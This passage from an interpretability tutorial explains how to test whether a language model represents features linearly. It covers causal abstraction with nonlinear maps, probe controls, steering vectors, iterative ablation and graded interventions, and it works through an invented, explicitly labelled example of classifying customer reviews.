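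Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof uses an unrestricted map as a lookup table. Since every input has its own activation, the map can label each activation with the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. If a swap creates a combination of labels that no input produces, the map can send that combination to an activation that yields the algorithm's answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The match is perfect, but the researcher's map carries out the algorithm's computation.

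Sutter and colleagues also tested this with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, swaps gave the algorithm's answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map scored almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

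The theorem does not guarantee that a researcher can learn such a map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. In an experiment with a small network that compared vectors, no map reached much more than 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector, apparently because even the nonlinear map was too small. Still, the results on untrained models show that the danger also exists in practice.

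Linear maps are still useful as a test because they can fail. A linear map can rotate an activation and pick out a subspace, but it cannot look up the answer for each input. If it succeeds on a trained model and fails on an untrained one, training has probably made the variable accessible to a linear map. This comparison still needs a control, since Sutter and colleagues note that a linear map sometimes scores higher than the network's accuracy and may be learning part of the task itself.

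None of this proves that the network is linear. Searching only over linear maps assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace, so if the search fails, the network may still store the variable in another form. If the search succeeds, the result applies only to that variable, at that layer, on the inputs tested, and later layers could still respond in highly nonlinear ways.

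## How can one test the linear view on a given model?

Testing the linear view takes several experiments, because a linear probe can detect a feature that doesn't affect the output or miss one that the model uses. Probes come first because they need only stored activations. Interventions require running the model again, so they come later, when the probe results can guide where to intervene.

The same invented example, with made-up numbers, illustrates each test. A language model receives a customer's review, then a question in the same language asking whether the customer was satisfied. It answers "yes", "no", "oui" or "non". The feature "French" is 1 if the text is in French and 0 if in English. The feature "negative" is 1 if the customer gave one or two stars and 0 for four or five.

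### Stating the claim

Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in it, the dataset, the feature, how to score errors and how much error to tolerate. It must also specify whether it concerns formation (a linear readout can recover the feature) or use (changing the representation produces the corresponding change in the output).

In the example, the claim about formation is that a weighted sum recovers each feature with an $R^2$ of at least 0.8 from the residual stream after layer 14, at the last token of the review. The claim about use is that adding a feature's vector there changes the answer accordingly. The test uses 2,000 reviews of hotels, books and phones, with 500 for each combination of language and verdict. The French and English reviews should differ only in language, so translations are ideal. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026)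 used at least 10,000 pairs of parallel sentences to find directions for the output language in seven models, and tested the directions on a separate collection.

Two scores measure the output. The language score is the average logit of "oui" and "non" minus the average logit of "yes" and "no". The verdict score is the average logit of "no" and "non" minus the average logit of "yes" and "oui".

Another useful check is whether the vector you store is the one you later edit. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that software for one common model family returns the last layer's activation after the final normalisation, while an edit usually changes it before that step; the mismatch produces no error message.

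Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

1. Representation: some readout predicts the feature better than a method that ignores the activation.
2. Accessibility: a readout of a stated type, such as a linear one, reaches a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's direction itself from the activations.
4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
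5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

A higher level doesn't always include the lower ones. For instance, a later layer may use a feature even if no readout recovers its value to the stated accuracy. Probes alone can support only the first two levels.

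### A linear probe on new combinations

One can train a linear probe for "negative" on three of the four combinations and test it on the fourth. If French negative reviews are missing from the training data, every French review there is positive, and the probe may learn "negative and not French", the kind of mistake that Barin-Pacela and colleagues described. It would then get nearly every French negative review wrong. But a probe that always answers "negative" would get them all right, so one should repeat the test with French positive reviews held out and average the two results. In the example, the probe is right on 98% of new reviews from combinations it was trained on and 94% of reviews from held-out ones, and its $R^2$ stays above 0.8.

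With more features, you can hold out many combinations at once. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) trained linear probes on 10% of all concept combinations and tested them on another 10%. The probes did better on models whose embeddings were closer to sums of concept vectors. This is a correlation across models, but it suggests the test measures something related to additive structure.

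A probe can also fail on new data because the scale of its readings has changed, even if the direction is still right. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained probes to read the positions of people and animals from an image model's activations on drawn scenes, then tested them on scenes in another drawing style. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell moderately, from 0.91 to 0.65, but $R^2$ fell as low as −58.8. Rescaling the readings with half of the new data raised $R^2$ to 0.16 for transfer one way between the styles and 0.31 for the other. So one should refit the probe's scale and constant before concluding that a direction doesn't carry over from English to French.

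### Controls for the probe

A probe can score high even if the model hasn't learned the feature. The simplest control shuffles the training labels and leaves the test labels alone, as *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does. The probe should then do no better than chance. If it does better, the experiment probably has an error, such as the same reviews appearing in both the training and test sets. This control can't detect a shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut.

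Shuffling labels within groups preserves the link between group and label. Suppose 70% of hotel reviews but only 30% of book reviews were negative. If you shuffle the labels separately for hotels and books, in both the training and the test data, a probe that recognises only the type of product can score 70%. A probe trained on the real labels therefore has to beat 70% rather than 50%. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to activations from a model's written reasoning, where position in the text alone partly predicts success. It shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat the control.

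*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control for memorisation that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels and defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For reviews of hotels, books and phones, you could give each item a random label that all its reviews share. If the real probe scores 97% and the control probe 58%, selectivity is 39 percentage points.

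Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's, is hard to interpret without both scores. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), it was negative for two grammatical properties because the control labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. The negative values don't mean the model lacked the grammatical information. For some other tasks, selectivity was higher than the real probe's score, because the test set contained only unseen word sequences and the control probe did worse than guessing the average.

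The last control is an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. Shi and colleagues describe a study of a chess-trained model in which probes on an untrained copy scored 0.89 for castling rights, which can be guessed fairly well from the move number. The probe on the untrained copy also has to be tuned properly. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiment, probes averaged an $R^2$ of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on the untrained one, but the untrained figure rose to 0.66 once they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation.

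Suppose that probes on the untrained copy in the example score 96% for "French" and 61% for "negative". Even random weights preserve much of the information about which words a text contains, and those words identify its language. The trained model's high score on "French" is therefore no evidence that training created the representation, although the model may still use it. Its score on "negative" is better evidence of learning.

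Kutluozen and colleagues also recommend the reverse test, which predicts the activation from the features. In the trained image model, the 12 positions explained only 18% of the activations' variance, compared with 2% in the untrained one. A low share rules out the claim that these features dominate the representation, but it is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since thousands of other features may share the same vector.

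### When the linear probe fails

If the linear probe scores poorly, one can try a small nonlinear probe, for example with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, on the same split and with the same controls. It should be small because a large enough network can compute the feature itself, as Sutter and colleagues showed for swap tests. One should also run the nonlinear probe on any baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP. In early layers, a nonlinear probe scored higher than a linear one, with a score of up to 0.214, but a nonlinear probe also scored 0.218 on a list of the words in the text. A linear probe scored 0.359 on that list, so a more flexible probe doesn't always score higher.

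*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten of 72 model-task pairs, the vector worked but the logit lens could not decode the answer. A two-layer nonlinear probe could decode it in five of those ten, even for inputs not used in training, and no readout succeeded in the other five. The logit lens isn't trained on the task, so its failure doesn't show that the information is stored nonlinearly. Showing that requires a linear probe trained on the same examples to fail as well.

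When a linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, there are at least three possible explanations, one of which is nonlinear superposition. Suppose that in general web text, "French" and "mentions chess" are equally rare and lie in opposite directions, as in the earlier example $h = f_1 - f_2$. The best linear probe for French has an $R^2$ of 0.5, because French raises the probe's output and mentions of chess lower it. If you leave out the texts that mention chess and refit the probe, it becomes almost perfect.

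The feature may also have several dimensions. For example, if the model stores the month of a hotel stay on a circle, a probe needs two weighted sums, one for the cosine of the month's angle and one for the sine. It is therefore worth letting a linear probe predict several coordinates before concluding that the representation is nonlinear.

Or the researcher may have chosen the wrong feature. Suppose the label is "this customer agrees with the previous one", but the model stores only the two customers' verdicts, each along its own direction. Agreement is then a product of the two verdicts, so a weighted sum of them can't recover it. The same is true of the colour of a stone in the Othello model, which is also a product of two stored features.

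As in the chess example, restricting the data restores the linear probe, but here the probe's direction depends on whether the previous customer was satisfied. "Agrees" means that this customer was satisfied if the previous one was, and dissatisfied otherwise, so the direction reverses between the two cases. In the chess example, the activation is $f_1$ without chess and $f_1 - 1$ with it, so only the constant changes.

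### Do the features add up within the activation?

Averaging the activations for each combination of language and verdict gives four vectors. Each is the overall average plus or minus a language effect, a verdict effect and an interaction, as in the decomposition that Houghton and colleagues used. If these three components have lengths 6, 4 and 1, their squares are 36, 16 and 1, so the interaction accounts for about 2% of the sum of squares.

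That percentage can be misleadingly small when one feature has a much larger effect than the other. Suppose the interaction is perpendicular to the verdict effect. Going from positive to negative then shifts the activation by twice the verdict effect plus or minus twice the interaction, depending on the language. The cosine similarity between the French shift and the English one is

$$\frac{4^2 - 1^2}{4^2 + 1^2} = 0.88.$$

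If the interaction had length 2, it would still be only 7% of the total, but the similarity would fall to 0.6, and no single vector would represent "negative" well in both languages. A test should therefore compare the interaction with the smaller of the two effects as well as with the total.

With only four combinations, you can't tell from these averages whether an interaction is a failure of addition or the effect of an unlabelled third feature, such as a form of politeness typical of French complaints. With more features, you can also use Guo and colleagues' test, which predicts the average activation for a combination left out of the fit.

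### Replacing the activation with the sum

The next step is to replace the activation with the overall average plus the vectors for "French" and "negative", as the labels require, and let the model continue. This deletes everything else the activation contained, so with only two features it is fair to measure only the language and verdict scores. With a large dictionary of features, researchers more often measure the loss and report the share recovered:

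$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss when the activation is replaced by a reference vector. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss after substitution is 2.4. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 4.0, the share recovered is 80%. If replacing it with zeros gives 10.0, the share is 95%. Shi and colleagues note that different studies use different references, so their percentages are not comparable.

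The reference also shows whether the test can distinguish a good reconstruction from a bad one. In the example, the verdict score on negative reviews is 4.0 normally, 3.9 with the substitute, and also 3.9 when the average activation replaces the real one. The model evidently gets the verdict from somewhere other than this activation, so the substitute's score is not evidence that the reconstruction is good.

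Judging a substitute by how much variance it explains can be just as misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split vectors for concepts into a part built from directions to which the model's output is sensitive and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the model had to name something from a category, swapping that part for another concept's brought the other concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped.

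### When the probe succeeds and the intervention fails

Suppose we add the vector for "negative" at the last token of a positive English review. The probe detected this feature with 97% accuracy, but the verdict score rises by only 0.1, no more than when we add a random vector of the same length.

We may have added the wrong vector if we used a probe's weights, which cancel interference from other features and so need not point along the feature's own direction. In the first section's example, the readout (1, −0.75) recovers a feature whose direction is (1, 0). Adding the readout vector would also change the second entry, which that feature never affects. For an exact readout of uncorrelated features, multiplying the readout vector by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a multiple of the feature direction.

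*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found this gap in almost every case. It tested ten layers in each of three models for both truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of average activations as the best probing directions were. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes only within the part of the activation space that strongly affects the output. These probes steered much better, and their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

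The steering strength may also be wrong, so experimenters should test several. They should compare directions at strengths that produce side effects of the same size, measured for example by the average change in next-token probabilities on unrelated text. A random vector of equal length is an essential control. In one of Srivastav's experiments, steering a small Qwen model from English to Chinese made 99.4% of the characters Chinese, while a random vector of the same length made only 2.7% Chinese. Srivastav also found that the layers where steering worked varied with the model, the pair of languages and which of the two was the target, so a failure at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

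If neither change helps, one can swap the whole activation between a positive and a negative review. If the two reviews' verdict scores differ by 8 but the swap moves the score by only 0.2, nothing at this token has much effect on the verdict by itself. Attention heads may take the verdict directly from earlier words like "disappointed". Either the feature is readable here but unused for this answer, or the model has a second copy that is sufficient without this one. Swapping the activations at several tokens together would help distinguish these cases.

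A probe may also combine information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe for a Gemma model into features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

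### One vector, then both

In the example, swapping whole activations at the last token of the question, after layer 20, moves the verdict score by 7.6. The probes give similar results there, so we move the test to this place and add each vector separately, then both together, starting from an English positive review:

| Vector added | Verdict score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | −6.0 |
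| French | −3.8 | 2.0 |
| Negative | 2.0 | −5.9 |
| Both | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Each vector mostly changes its own score. The output interaction for the verdict is 1.7 + 3.8 − 2.0 − 4.0 = −0.5, or 8% of the 6.0 points that "negative" adds on its own. For the language score, it is −0.2, or 2.5% of the effect of "French". If we had set a tolerance of 10% beforehand, the effects would count as additive at this strength.

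We can also test the sixth level by making a prediction before running the model. If both vectors are added at half strength, the linear view predicts a verdict score of −4.0 + 3.0 + 0.1 = −0.9. Suppose we try this on restaurant reviews, a category we didn't use to compute the vectors, with the same starting scores, and measure −1.3. The error of 0.4 is within the tolerance of 0.6. A few such successful predictions are better evidence than a large effect at one chosen strength, but they don't exclude the dormant pathways described earlier. Swapping the component along the vector between real reviews wouldn't exclude them either.

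### Removing what the probe found

To test whether the model needs a feature, researchers often delete the probe's direction and measure how much the model's performance drops. Jiang shows why this is inadequate. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads only the first entry. Deleting that entry disables the probe, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first entry and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though $y$ is still present in both cases.

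Jiang tested this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang deleted a probe's direction, a new probe almost always matched the original probe's accuracy. Jiang therefore kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance. Doing this in two pretrained models removed 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed under 3%. In one case, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, which would have suggested that the model didn't need the information.

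In the example, deleting one direction for "negative" lowers the verdict score on negative reviews from 4.0 to 1.5, but a new probe still detects "negative" with 95% accuracy. After twelve deletions, probes do no better than chance and the verdict score is 0.2, compared with 3.9 after deleting twelve random directions. The model therefore seems to need something in those twelve dimensions. However, they may also contain other features that affect the verdict, and a nonlinear readout might still find "negative" in what remains.

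The final test compares a component's direct credit with the effect of changing its output. Suppose one attention head's direct credit for the verdict score is 1.0 on a negative review and −1.0 on a matching positive review. Replacing its output on the negative review with its output on the positive one should lower the score by 2.0 if no later component responds, but the measured fall is only 0.8. Later components can respond to the replacement, and the final normalisation can also change the result, so *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their individual credits but doesn't assume that these add up to the effect of an intervention.

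To find out whether the response is linear, replace the output gradually. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\, a(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\, a(x'),$$

where $a(x)$ and $a(x')$ are the component's activations on the two matching inputs. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = -1$ the replacement is complete. If the score falls by 0.4 halfway and 0.8 at the end, later components probably oppose the head with a fixed strength. If it falls by 1.0 halfway and 0.8 at the end, a backup has probably switched on.

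In four language models, the paper fitted a straight line to the effects of three doses on each of 81 later directions that the edited components could affect. For 68 of these, the slope was reliably different from zero, and the lines predicted the effects of intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of each direction's range. The responses levelled off at doses beyond full replacement, so the linear description applies only within the range of values the two inputs produce.

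### From results to a diagnosis

| Pattern of results | Diagnosis | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The linear probe works on new combinations and beats its controls. Adding the vector has the expected effect, a random vector does not, and joint effects add up. | Linearly readable and used | The vector may open a pathway that real inputs don't use, or stop working at other strengths or on other data. |
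| The linear probe fails and a small nonlinear one succeeds. Leaving out texts with some other feature restores the linear probe, and its direction stays the same when that feature is present. | Non-linear superposition | The nonlinear probe may compute the feature itself. |
| One weighted sum fails, but several together recover the feature. Swapping the whole subspace works better than changing one direction. | Multidimensional feature | Several separate features may happen to vary together. |
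| Both features are readable, but the vector for one depends on the other, or the effect of adding both differs from the sum of the separate effects in logits. | Genuine interaction | There may be an unlabelled third feature, or the vectors may be too long. |
| The probe beats its controls, but neither adding the vector nor swapping the whole activation changes the behaviour. | Readable but unused at this place | The model may have a second copy, or use the feature for a different behaviour. |
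| The linear probe fails for this label but works for a related one, or its direction reverses when another variable changes. | Wrong choice of feature | The new label may only be correlated with what the model represents. |
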